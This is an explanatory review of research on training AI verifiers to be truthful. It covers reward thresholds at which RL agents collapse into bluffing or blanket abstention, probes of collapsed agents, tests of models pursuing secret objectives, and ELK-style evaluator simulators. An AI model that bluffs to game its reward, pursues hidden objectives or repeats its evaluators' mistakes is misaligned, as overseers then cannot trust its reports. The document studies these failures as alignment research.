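Let h be the probability that the agent calls a given program faulty. Bottman and Oblomkov show that a GRPO group of n answers pushes the agent towards "faulty" by an expected amount proportional to

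(n − 1) × h(1 − h) × (average reward for "faulty" − average reward for "correct")

The factor h(1 − h) is 0.25 when the agent is undecided and zero when it always gives the same verdict, since a group teaches the agent to prefer one verdict only if it contains both. The difference in rewards is pr − b on a faulty program and −b on a correct one. Adding up the pushes from all programs gives the full condition for the agent to become more likely to report a fault:

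p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (Wₒ × c) / (Wₜ × b)

Wₜ is the sum of h(1 − h) over the faulty programs, and Wₒ is the same sum over the correct ones. p̃ is the success rate of attempts, weighted towards programs on which the agent is undecided. c is how much more reward the right verdict earns than the wrong one on the correct programs. For code, c equals b. The coupling s is the effect of an update from a correct program on the verdict about a faulty one, relative to the effect of an update from another faulty program. It is 0 if the agent's verdicts on the two kinds of program move independently, and 1 if they move together. The condition is an approximation that assumes small steps and replaces the pairwise effects with their averages.

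For one code model, s was 0.89 and Wₒ/Wₜ was 1.04 before training, so κ was about 0.92. After allowing for the difference between p̃ and p, pr/b had to exceed about 2.1, twice the baseline figure, for the agent to become more truthful about faulty programs from the first step. But as the agent becomes sure of its verdicts on correct programs, Wₒ approaches zero and κ shrinks. This leaves the baseline comparison, with the agent's current success rate in place of its initial one.

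### Thresholds in seven conditions

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the baseline on three tasks. The main one was solving puzzles in Datalog, a simple logic language. Each puzzle has facts, rules and a goal, and the agent must decide whether the goal follows. If A and B are facts, C follows from A and B, and D follows from C, then D is derivable. If the last rule is instead that D follows from F, and nothing leads to F, then D is underivable. An agent can prove "derivable" by listing the steps, and "underivable" by listing everything that does follow. Both answers can therefore be checked, but the researchers deliberately gave a reward of 0.6 for "derivable" without a valid proof, so that it stood in for "correct". They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on puzzles whose proofs were two or three levels deep.

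When Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded only verdicts with valid proofs, the agent gave the true verdict on 90% to 99.5% of underivable puzzles throughout training. They also used this reward to prepare "sharpened" starting models with a higher p. Where both answers have proofs, developers can avoid the problem by giving no reward for an unproved answer.

The second task uses MBPP functions, half of them with one deliberate error. In one faulty copy, a formula for the terms of an arithmetic progression has n − 2 where it should have n − 1. With a first term of 1 and steps of 2, the fifth term should be 9, but the copy returns 7. The two code models were a 3-billion-parameter model and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Before reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter model called this copy correct in its most probable answer, but three of its eight sampled answers contained an input that exposed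 the error. Answering "correct" earned a reward of 0.3 on every program without any tests being run, so each faulty program was treated as one that the tests had missed. If tests missed only a share m of the faulty programs, a bluff would earn mb on average, and attempts to expose the error could beat it with a lower average reward.

In the third task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered school mathematics problems from GSM8K. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned −L, and "I don't know", the safe option, earned 0. Adding L to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged and puts the task in the same form, with b = L and r = 1 + L.

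Bottman and Oblomkov measure what they call honesty by the share of underivable puzzles or faulty programs on which the agent gives the true verdict, though this is strictly truthfulness. For the mathematics, they use the share of problems the agent answers. A run *survives* if the share is at least 60% at the end and *collapses* if it is at most 20%. The table gives the nearest values of pr/b at which every run collapsed or survived, with the number of runs in brackets.

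| Task and starting model | p | All collapse at | All survive at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, two levels | 0.77 | 0.80 (2) | 0.95 (4) |
| Puzzles, two levels, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 (1) | 1.10 (1) |
| Puzzles, three levels | 0.66 | 0.80 (1) | 1.07 (2) |
| Puzzles, three levels, sharpened | 0.77 | none found | 1.07 (3) |
| Code, 3B model | 0.735 | 0.95 (1) | 2.00 (1) |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 (1) | 2.00 (1) |
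| School mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 (2) | 0.94 (1) |

No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse. For code, however, both models became less truthful about faults at a ratio of 1.25. They reported 39% and 49% of faulty programs after training, compared with 66% and 65% before. Several of the other ranges are also wide, and most of the limits in the table rest on one run.

The clearest evidence that p matters comes from the three-level puzzles. With r fixed at 1.39 times b, the ordinary model (pr/b = 0.92) survived in none of three runs, while the sharpened model (pr/b = 1.07) survived in all three. Sharpening had also increased the model's confidence in its verdicts on derivable puzzles, so the higher success rate may not explain the whole difference.

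For the mathematics problems, the highest safe penalty calculated from the baseline is L = p/(1 − p) = 2.34. At a quarter of this penalty, the agent abstained on 1% to 3% of new problems. At four times the penalty, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training, which the best policy under that reward would still have answered. Training can therefore teach the agent to treat all questions the same way, even though the answering threshold applies to each question separately.

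With the penalty 1.25 times as large, the agent still answered 94% of problems. It had to be right about 75% of the time for answering to earn more reward on average than abstaining, and training raised its accuracy above that level within 40 steps. Most of its new abstentions were sensible. It abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved at most five times out of eight, and on 1% of the others.

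Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found a similar collapse in a maze. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, a smaller reward for reaching an easy safe square, and nothing for hitting a wall or running out of time. When the reward for the safe square was 0.4, GRPO soon produced an agent that always went there. With a closely related algorithm, every safe-square reward they tried from 0.3 upwards had the same effect, and the agent learned a useful policy only if that reward was lower than its success rate. In Bottman and Oblomkov's notation, this condition is b < pr with r = 1.

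Arora and colleagues also explain why such collapses tend to last. As one outcome takes up nearly all of the agent's probability, the updates shrink in proportion to what is left for the others. Their remedy, GracefulRL, stops using the average reward as the objective. If c is the value of falling back, it raises

(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(1 − chance of error)

The first term falls without limit as the chance of success approaches zero, so training keeps pushing the agent to attempt the task. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while right answers were 3.1 percentage points lower than with ordinary training. However, GracefulRL would need to be changed for tasks where the safe option is a bluff, because it would count the bluff as an acceptable outcome.

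### Real checks and random pay

If the agent's success rate never changed, whether pr exceeded b would determine the outcome of every run once κ had faded. But a checker rewards only successful attempts, so training can improve the attempts, and an agent that starts below the threshold may rise above it. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this with a control called the lottery, which gives reward r at random, regardless of the proof, with a probability equal to the starting model's success rate. The checker and the lottery give the same average reward at the start of training, but as proofs improve, the average rises only under the checker.

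On the two-level puzzles with pr/b = 0.95, attempts had to succeed 81% of the time to beat bluffs, and the starting model's attempts succeeded 77% of the time. In all four runs with the checker, the share of underivable puzzles that the agent reported as underivable first fell to between 6% and 48%, while its remaining attempts improved. By step 160, its success rate on new puzzles had reached 86% to 87%, and the share of underivable puzzles it reported correctly had recovered to between 68% and 85%. In all four lottery runs, that share ended at 1% or less.

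An agent could also raise its success rate by attempting only easy puzzles. To check for this, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the attempts with the starting model's record on the same puzzles. The success rate of attempts late in training was about 12 percentage points higher than the starting model's. About 11 of these points came from better proofs and one from easier puzzles.

Recovery depends on the agent improving before it stops making attempts, which is why Bottman and Oblomkov call honesty a race. At pr/b = 0.80, attempts would have had to succeed about 97% of the time for the agent to recover, and it had almost stopped making them by step 40. At 0.93, one of two checked runs survived. Bottman and Oblomkov also compared nine pairs of runs below the threshold, with one checked run and one lottery run in each pair. Five checked runs survived, two ended between survival and collapse,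 and two collapsed. All nine lottery runs collapsed. Above the threshold, both lottery runs survived, but their attempts succeeded only 77% of the time, compared with 86% and 87% with the checker.

They also built a simulation of the race and recorded its forecast for the three-level puzzles at pr/b = 0.92 before those runs had finished. The forecast gave each checked run a 4% to 13% chance of surviving and predicted that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three checked runs survived, but this is weak confirmation, because the same figures imply a 66% to 88% chance that none would. The forecast that the checked runs would stay ahead of the lottery runs was more informative. The checked runs ended with 20% to 47% true verdicts, and the lottery runs with 0.2% or less. For the two-level puzzles at 0.93, two versions of the simulation put the chance of survival at 15% and 59%, so the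 simulation is a poor guide to any single run near the threshold.

### The early dip and the cost of overpaying

In runs just above the threshold, the agent got worse before it improved. On the two-level puzzles with pr/b at 1.07 and 1.25, the share of true verdicts on underivable puzzles fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then recovered to between 94% and 98%. The pull from the derivable puzzles explains this. At first 1 + κ was about 3.7, far above the ratio in any of these runs. It fell to the level of p̃r/b within 11 to 18 steps, as the agent became sure of the derivable puzzles. The agent's verdicts in training began to improve only at steps 29 to 34, partly because the learning algorithm averages recent updates, which prolongs the effect of the early pull.

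The same coupling also works in the other direction. Rewarding the agent for reporting faults makes it more likely to call correct programs faulty as well. Above a certain ratio this effect outweighs what the agent learns from the correct programs themselves. Bottman and Oblomkov put that ceiling at

p̃r/b = 1 + (Wₒ × c) / (s′ × Wₜ × b)

where s′ is the coupling from faulty programs to correct ones. From measurements made before training, they calculated a ceiling of about 2.2 in terms of pr/b for both code models. These are the results, all after 100 steps except for Phi at 1.25, which had 200:

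| Model and pr/b | Faulty programs called faulty: lowest, final | Correct programs called correct: final | Average of the two final figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B code model, before training | 66% | 80% | 73% |
| 0.95 | 0%, 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 1.25 | 0%, 39% | 97% | 68% |
| 2.00 | 50%, 74% | 79% | 76.5% |
| 3.00 | 87%, 93% | 45% | 69% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, before training | 65% | 74% | 69.5% |
| 0.95 | 1%, 3% | 100% | 51.5% |
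| 1.25 | 7%, 49% | 94% | 71.5% |
| 1.60 | 24%, 58% | 86% | 72% |
| 2.00 | 47%, 66% | 78% | 72% |
| 3.00 | 72%, 87% | 52% | 69.5% |

At a ratio of 3, both models flagged about half of the correct programs as faulty. A developer who measured only how many faults the agent reported would have thought these runs were the best. Changing the reward mostly changed which mistakes the agent made. The test set had equal numbers of faulty and correct programs, so the last column gives overall accuracy. It rose by at most 3.5 points in any run, a gain small enough that chance might account for much of it.

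The dip disappears only above a ratio of about 2.1 and the ceiling is about 2.2, so almost no ratio would make these agents report more faults from the start without also accusing more correct programs. The usable range was much wider for the puzzles, where the agent still said "derivable" on at least 97.5% of derivable puzzles even at a ratio of 3. A valid proof of "derivable" earned 1, compared with 0.6 for an unproved claim, which strengthened the incentive to give the right verdict.

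Leaving the correct programs out of training removes the dip but makes too high a reward much more harmful. At a ratio of 1.25, the 3B code model trained only on faulty programs reported 92% of faults by step 10 and all of them by step 20. By step 30 it also called every correct program faulty. *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder version in models trained to repair faulty programs and rewarded for any repair that passed the tests. When asked to fix correct programs, a 4-billion-parameter model left 19.3% unchanged after training, compared with 30.6% before. For a 27-billion-parameter model the share fell from 31.1% to 26.9%. Adding a reward for changing only the lines that needed it raised the smaller model's share to 48.0%, although its training still included no correct programs.

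### Paying generously and then cutting the reward

These results suggest that developers could first train with a real checker and a ratio well above 1, which improves the agent's proofs and lets it become sure of the items on which the unchecked verdict is right. They could then measure its new success rate, pₜ, and lower the reward for proofs as long as pₜr/b stays above 1, even to a level at which the untrained model would have collapsed.

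Bottman and Oblomkov trained the two-level puzzle model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, which raised its success rate from 77% to 87%. They then cut the reward to a level at which the starting model's ratio would have been 0.95 and the trained model's was 1.06. Over the next 100 steps, the agent gave the true verdict on 89% to 99% of underivable puzzles. Bluffs returned after the cut, rose to about 8% of its answers on these puzzles during training, then declined. When the lottery replaced the checker for the first 100 steps, the success rate stayed at 76%. After the same cut, with the checker now in use, the agent fell to 29% before ending at 83%.

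For the three-level puzzles, the generous phase was the sharpening described above, which rewarded only valid proofs for 200 steps. Under the lower reward, the sharpened model stayed at or above 67% in three runs and ended at 78% to 82%. The model trained with the lower reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% and ended at 20% to 47%.

The schedule is most useful where keeping the reward high does harm, as it did for code. But the researchers tried it only on the puzzles, where a permanently high reward worked well. At each depth they used only one model from the high-reward phase, so the three later runs on three-level puzzles share a starting point. On code, the high-reward phase would have to keep the ratio below about 2.2 or end before the agent learnt to call correct programs faulty.

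### What a collapsed agent still represents

An agent that calls every underivable puzzle derivable might have lost the ability to tell derivable and underivable puzzles apart. Bottman and Oblomkov looked for the distinction in the network's internal activations using a *linear probe*, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of them. They fitted the probe before reinforcement learning, using puzzles whose answers they knew, and did not change it afterwards. It was 99% accurate on the starting model for two-level puzzles.

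They then applied the probe to ten collapsed versions of that model. Its scores put a randomly chosen pair of puzzles, one derivable and one underivable, in the right order 92% to 99% of the time. The collapsed agents therefore still represented the difference between the two kinds of puzzle, even though their answers no longer reflected it. This is why Bottman and Oblomkov describe the collapse as bluffing.

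It is less clear whether the agents still believed that the underivable puzzles were underivable. Training had moved the probe's scores for these puzzles towards "derivable", and at its original cutoff the probe classified 55% to 98% of them as derivable. Somebody using the probe as a lie detector would have accepted most of the bluffs unless they had known answers with which to reset the cutoff. The researchers had such answers for the puzzles, but developers would lack them for the questions on which they most need a probe. The paper reports no probe results for code or school mathematics.

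### Larger agents and ordinary tests

Bottman and Oblomkov's agents all had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters and trained for at most 200 steps. Each code result comes from a single run. Their code reward is also an extreme case, because it never detects a bluff.

Ordinary tests detect many faults, and training with an imperfect set of them may do little damage. Zhang compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model rewarded for passing MBPP's original tests with one rewarded for passing the extended tests. After 400 steps, the second was only 0.20 percentage points better on new tasks. The wrong programs that earned rewards were mostly of kinds the model had already written before training, and their share did not grow. The model wrote programs rather than judging them, so it could not bluff with a one-word answer.

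Deng and colleagues trained a much larger judge, with 35 billion parameters, on contest programs. At first they rewarded it only for the right verdict. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, "faulty" was now the easy answer. The judge went from using its tools to test programs 4.9 times per attempt to less than once, and its accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%.

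They then gave a reward of 0.05 for a correct "faulty" verdict without evidence, a further 0.75 for an input that made the program fail, and smaller rewards for intermediate steps. A "correct" verdict earned 1 if the program passed the official tests, so calling a faulty program correct usually earned nothing. Training with this reward raised the share of faulty programs for which the agent found a working counterexample from 40.6% to 62.7%, and the accuracy of its verdicts on new contest problems from 71.4% to 87.4%.

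Even at this size, the agent tended to make fewer mistakes of one kind but more of the other. When Deng and colleagues added a penalty of 0.5 for calling a faulty program correct, the accuracy of its "correct" verdicts on hard problems rose from 77.8% to 81.0%. But the share of correct programs it recognised fell from 76.7% to 62.9%, and the researchers left the penalty out of the final version.

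## When rewarding truth also rewards honesty

Developers usually cannot see what an agent believes, so they reward true answers and hope to get honest ones. Friedl and colleagues give two reasons this can work. First, an agent that pursues the reward does best by stating its best guess, even if its picture of the world is wrong. Second, if the agent is capable enough and has enough information to settle the question, its best guess is the truth.

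### The best guess earns the most

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one favours the answer the agent considers most likely, which is the honest one. Suppose the referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time earns this reward, and an infallible video assistant checks every call after the match. The referee does best by following the linesmen, although some of those calls will be wrong.

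An agent expects to earn the most by being honest, even if its model of the world is badly wrong. Friedl and colleagues describe another referee, who wrongly believes that his linesmen take bribes and that their signals are uninformative. In fact, the linesmen are never wrong. Suppose that, from his own view of the play, he thinks there is a 60% chance that the scorer was offside, but the linesmen signal onside. A referee who trusted them to be right 99% of the time would lower that probability to 1.5% and allow the goal. The suspicious referee stays at 60% and disallows it. He expects to earn 0.6 but earns nothing, because the scorer was onside. Any other call would have been dishonest, and he would have expected to earn less from it.

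The trusting referee already makes the best use of the information he has, but better information would help him. The suspicious referee has all the information he needs but lacks an accurate model.

### From good performance to an accurate model

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent needs an accurate causal model to perform well under a wide enough range of conditions. A causal model describes which facts tend to occur together and what would happen if somebody changed one of them. The changes in the theorem are *local interventions* and random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable without regard to the others, by fixing it at some value, shifting it or swapping its values. The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot retrain. Its *regret* is the expected reward it loses compared with the best possible policy.

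The proof works by inferring the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent has to say whether the grass is wet without seeing it, and earns 1 for a right answer. An experimenter makes it rain with probability q, which the agent knows, and otherwise keeps the grass dry. If rain wets the grass with probability w, the grass is wet with probability qw, so an optimal agent switches from "dry" to "wet" when q passes 1/(2w). If it switches at q = 0.625, w must be 0.8. Repeating the experiment with rain ruled out gives the chance of wet grass without rain, and comparing that with w shows whether rain affects the grass. With enough such experiments, the experimenter can reconstruct the whole model, including facts that the agent never observes directly.

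An agent with a little regret may switch slightly too early or too late. If it loses at most 0.05 under any mixture, the experimenter's estimate of w will be between 0.76 and 0.84. Halving the permitted loss roughly halves the error. More generally, Richens and Everitt prove that the error shrinks in proportion to regret when regret is small. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct model can achieve low regret.

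One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a particular treatment. To keep making good decisions without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI would need an equally accurate model to do the same.

### Theorem 4.1 step by step

In Theorem 4.1, Friedl and colleagues use this result to show when honest answers are true. The theorem applies to a fact Y that the agent is "in a position to correctly guess", meaning that, whatever the agent observes, one value of Y is the most likely and that value is true with probability 1. They prove that this condition is equivalent to certainty, because if the most likely value is never wrong given particular observations, its probability given those observations is 1. The referee whose linesmen are 99% accurate does not meet this condition,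 however good his model is.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. In the true model, the agent's observations give the true value of Y a probability of 1 and every other value a probability of 0.
2. The agent's regret is at most δ under every local change of conditions. By Richens and Everitt's theorem, each probability in its causal model is therefore wrong by at most a constant times δ.
3. The probability of Y given the observations depends on many of these numbers, so their errors add up. For small δ, the total error is still at most Kδ, where K is a constant that depends on the environment.
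4. The agent therefore gives the true value a probability of at least 1 − Kδ, and every other value at most Kδ.
5. Once Kδ is below one half, the true value is the agent's best guess.
6. An honest policy states the best guess and a truthful policy states the truth, so the two kinds of policy are now the same.

If K were 10, an agent that never lost more than 0.04 would give the truth a probability of at least 0.6. Nobody knows K for a realistic environment. It grows with the number of causes behind Y and the number of values they can take, and it grows if some observations are rare. An error of 0.001 in the probability of a combination of facts hardly matters for a gauge reading that occurs every other day, but it can reverse the conclusion for one that occurs once in 1,000 days.

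Evidence rarely settles a question completely, so Theorem 4.1 doesn't apply to most real questions. The simpler argument about expected reward still applies, but it guarantees only that the answer will be honest, and an honest answer may be false.

### What the theorem assumes

The agent must perform well under every local change to every variable that influences its reward, including variables developers cannot observe or control. For example, developers can collect weather reports from hot and cold countries, but they cannot switch off the sunshine to see how the agent's answers change. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that performs well under fewer changes to have learnt a less complete model.

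The best policy must also depend on how the world works. The simplest reward for the weather reporter fails this condition because it compares answers with readings in the agent's own report. Copying those readings gets a perfect score of 1 in any climate, so the agent can do it without learning anything about weather. If developers check its answers against a second station, the agent has to learn how its own readings relate to the weather outside. This is another reason to train on withheld measurements.

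The theorem assumes that the agent's answers do not affect anything else that determines its reward, so it does not cover a forecast that causes a bank to fail. Richens and Everitt made this assumption mainly to simplify the proofs and expect that others can remove it. According to Friedl and colleagues, Ceriscioli and Mohan partly removed it in 2025.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables. If an agent represents the weather in terms that do not correspond to "sunshine", it is unclear what an honest answer about sunshine would be. The agent must also be right about what it observes, so the theorem does not cover an agent that misreads 12 °C as 17 °C. The feedback must contain no mistakes that the agent can learn, and the agent must keep pursuing the same reward in new situations, which correct feedback does not ensure.

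Even if all these conditions could be met, the theorem would not show that training produces such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data do not determine. For example, records showing that two things occur together are usually consistent with either one causing the other.

### What finite training reinforces

Economists have long known how to reward people for revealing private information. In a Vickrey auction, the highest sealed bid wins but the winner pays the second-highest bid, so bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. This works because the winner receives the object, but Friedl and colleagues point out that a deployed agent usually gets no reward for a true answer. Training therefore has to produce an agent that stays honest without a reward.

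Real training also has to deal with false beliefs the agent already holds. Suppose an agent is fairly sure that a battle took place in 1643, when the right date is 1645, and one of its eight sampled answers happens to be "1645". GRPO strongly reinforces that answer. This might correct the agent's belief, or it might teach the agent to give an answer it still considers false, and the reward is the same either way. If all eight answers are "1643", GRPO changes nothing, but training by imitation would still push the agent towards "1645".

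### Teaching a model to admit mistakes

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested what happens when the truth and a model's apparent belief conflict. Their method, self-report fine-tuning, trains a model by imitation to make factual mistakes and then admit them. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each in two short conversations, one where the model answers correctly and one where it answers wrongly. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies correctly. After training on these 770 conversations, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 39% of new questions of this kind falsely, but it correctly reported whether an answer had been true 96% of the time.

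The researchers tested whether this honesty would spread to very different situations. They gave the model an ordinary task and a second objective that it was told to keep secret. In one task it had to book flights for visitors while favouring American Airlines, although those flights cost far more. In another it had to plan a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outsider. In the other two it posed as a tutor while trying to obtain the user's email address or pass on a suspicious link. The tasks took 20 to 150 turns, and the researchers then questioned the model about its objectives.

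| | GPT-4.1 before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a hidden objective by asking directly (1 is perfect) | 0 | 0.98 |
| Details of the objective revealed, by task | 0% | 28% to 100% |
| Obeying a system instruction that conflicts with the user's | 72% | 61% |

The detection score counts both missed objectives and false alarms, and the trained model hardly ever confessed to an objective it did not have. In three of the four tasks, it revealed just as much when it had an innocent cover story to offer. Questions about harm worked much less well, with scores of 0.32 and 0.55. The training made the model more likely to admit its hidden objectives but did not stop it from pursuing them.

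The last row of the table suggests another explanation for the confessions, which is that the model may have become less obedient and so less likely to follow the instruction to keep a secret. Li and colleagues think this contributed but was probably not the main cause. The objectives came from written instructions, so the results may not apply to goals that a model acquires during training.

### When the truth and the model's belief conflict

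On the school questions, the true answer was normally also the one the model believed. To separate the two, Li and colleagues chose questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, that the model had got wrong in all ten attempts. On each of these questions it had given the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time, which they took as evidence that it believed that answer. They then trained two versions of the model to reply differently when asked whether an answer was true:

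| Answer the model had just given | Reply that matches the truth | Reply that matches the model's belief |
|---|---|---|
| The true answer | "Yes" | "No" |
| Its usual wrong answer | "No" | "Yes" |

Training the model on replies that matched the truth largely stopped honesty from carrying over to the hidden-objective tasks. Training it on replies that matched its beliefs restored much of this effect, though it remained weaker than in the original experiment, where truth and belief agreed. This is probably because a model trained on the true replies had to vouch for answers it thought wrong and disown answers it thought right, so the developers' correct labels were, for this model, examples of lying.

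This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that rewarding truth can fail to teach honesty, but it is an extreme case. Every training question was one the model consistently got wrong. Repeating an answer is also imperfect evidence of belief, since a model may repeat a guess in which it has little confidence. The researchers also used imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

A smaller share of conflicting examples may still do harm. When Li and colleagues reversed a random 10% of the admissions in the original data, honesty spread less. Those reversed replies contradicted both the truth and the model's belief, so the result does not show what would happen if a model were confidently wrong about 10% of its training questions. Developers could reduce the risk by leaving out such questions, or by supplying evidence for the right answer so that the model has a reason to change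 its belief.

When the model learnt only to admit mistakes, and not to produce them as well, it revealed no details of its objectives in any task. Li and colleagues concluded that a model has to practise admitting the kind of mistakes it makes itself. In a follow-up from spring 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li reached the opposite conclusion, that honesty training generalises better "off-policy", meaning on answers the model would not have produced itself. They also note that the original method leads the model to make more factual mistakes on questions similar to the training questions.

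Li and colleagues also tried to avoid such side effects by leaving the working model unchanged and using the trained copy only to answer questions about the finished task. The detection score fell from 0.98 to 0.90, the copy revealed fewer details, and the cover stories now reduced what it revealed in every task.

### Whether language models have beliefs

This assumes that a language model can have beliefs, which some researchers dispute. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) respond to Murray Shanahan's argument that a basic language model does not really know anything because it only predicts sequences of text. They argue that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans came to track the truth about many things because that helped them survive and reproduce.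 A language model might likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text.

Whether it does so is an empirical question. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for calling something inside a model a belief, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** The representation should mostly be right about things the model ought to know. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that had seemed to detect whether a model believed simple statements. When they added statements containing "not", accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had probably picked up something that merely coincided with truth in the original statements.
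- **Coherence.** Rewording a statement should not change the belief, and a model that believes "Paris is in France" should disbelieve its negation. Coherence is not enough by itself, because "most Westerners believe this" can be just as coherent a property as "this is true".
- **Uniformity.** The same representation should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that models sometimes represented truth differently even in affirmative and negative statements about cities.
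- **Use.** The model should rely on the representation when it chooses what to write. If researchers altered its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, the model might recommend taking a newspaper out in the rain instead.

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any language model meets these requirements. They look inside the model because they consider its behaviour too limited to reveal stable beliefs, and because nobody can pay a model for accurate forecasts. Li and colleagues' long tasks show that the first reason has weakened since 2024. The second holds for offers of money in a conversation, but developers can build the same scoring rules into the model's training reward.

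Ward and co-authors define belief by behaviour alone. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) explain in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that an agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that it was false. Their example is a game in which one player is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. This player chooses whether to defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees only that choice wants to attack a weak player but not a strong one. Both kinds of player do best by defending, and the opponent then does best by not attacking. When the player is weak, the opponent falsely believes that the player is strong, because it acts as it would if it had seen a strong player and would have attacked if it had seen a weak one.

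The suspicious referee likewise counts as believing the scorer was offside, because he would have allowed the goal if he had seen that the scorer was onside. Richens and Everitt's theorem concerns belief in this behavioural sense. It shows that an agent's policy contains the same information as a causal model, but not that the agent has a single internal representation of truth that a probe could read.

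The two approaches can disagree about whether an agent is lying. Suppose an agent trained to bluff calls every puzzle derivable, and would do so even after observing that a puzzle was underivable. Its answers do not depend on whether a puzzle is derivable, so under the behavioural definition they reveal no belief about that, even if a probe can distinguish derivable puzzles from underivable ones. Under Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements, researchers would also have to find out whether the agent uses that distinction.

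## Why correct feedback can still train an agent to match its evaluator

An agent can have accurate beliefs and still not report them. Theorem 4.1 shows when a capable agent's honest answers are true, but not that training makes the agent honest. An agent that predicts the evaluator's verdict gives the same answer as one that reports its own belief on any question the evaluator judges correctly, so both earn the same reward. Their answers differ only on questions the evaluator would get wrong, and the developers can't give a correct reward on those questions.

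### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the report in which ARC posed the problem, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system's *predictor* uses the camera's images so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

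Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still show a diamond. But the predictor could hardly forecast that video correctly without internally representing the swap or the tampering. The developers therefore add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on scenes in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, so people can label every answer correctly.

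At least two reporters would get a perfect score on these scenes. The *direct translator* puts the predictor's internal representation of the vault into words. If the predictor records what is at each position, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The *human simulator* uses only the video and the actions, and predicts what a person who saw them would conclude. If a stronger AI later swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

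People produced the labels, so Christiano and colleagues call the human simulator "in some sense the correct way to produce labels". Training would favour the simulator over a truthful agent if people made mistakes that the agent could learn, and would favour neither if they made none.

### Two goals that fit the same training

Friedl and colleagues treat this as a case of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite a well-known example from 2022. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game, and it learnt to run to the right, where the coin had always been. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully through the level but went past the coin.

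The formal version compares the training reward U with some other goal Ũ. Friedl and colleagues call the training *ambiguous* between them if exactly the same policies are best for both in every training situation. Ũ *substantially diverges* from U if, in some other situation, every policy that is best for Ũ earns far less U than the agent could have earned. In the video game, U rewards touching the coin and Ũ rewards reaching the right-hand end.

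Their Lemma 1 states that if training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, and might produce any agent that is optimal in the training situations, then it might produce one that misgeneralises. The proof constructs such an agent:

1. Take an agent with an accurate model of the world that follows the best policy for Ũ in every situation.
2. Because training is ambiguous, this agent's policies are also the best ones for U in every training situation.
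3. Training might produce any agent of which that is true, so it might produce this one.
4. Because Ũ substantially diverges from U, there is a new situation in which the agent does very badly by U.

Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to an evaluator who makes no mistakes in the training situations but would make one somewhere else. Let Y be the fact in question, D the agent's answer and E the answer the evaluator considers right. The two goals are

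U = 1 if D is the most likely value of Y, given what the agent observes, and 0 otherwise

Ũ = 1 if D = E, and 0 otherwise

During training, the most likely value of E is always the most likely value of Y, so the same policies are best for both U and Ũ. In the situation where the evaluator is mistaken, the two values differ, so the honest policy is best for U, but repeating the evaluator's mistake is best for Ũ. By Lemma 1, training might produce the evaluation simulator.

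In Theorem 5.1, the result about learnable mistakes, the agent might come to believe the evaluator's mistakes. The proof of Theorem 5.2 avoids this weakness. It only has to show that a dishonest agent is possible, so it can choose one whose beliefs are accurate.

### The 101st snippet

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that judges whether code snippets are correct and a human engineer who labels the training examples. Suppose the engineer labels 100 snippets, 60 correct and 40 faulty, and gets every label right. The 101st snippet fails only when it receives an empty list, and the engineer would miss the fault.

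| Snippets | Truth | Engineer's verdict | Honest agent: answer, reward | Evaluation simulator: answer, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 60 | correct | correct | "correct", 1 each | "correct", 1 each |
| 61 to 100 | faulty | faulty | "faulty", 1 each | "faulty", 1 each |
| 101 | faulty | correct | "faulty", 0 | "correct", 1 |

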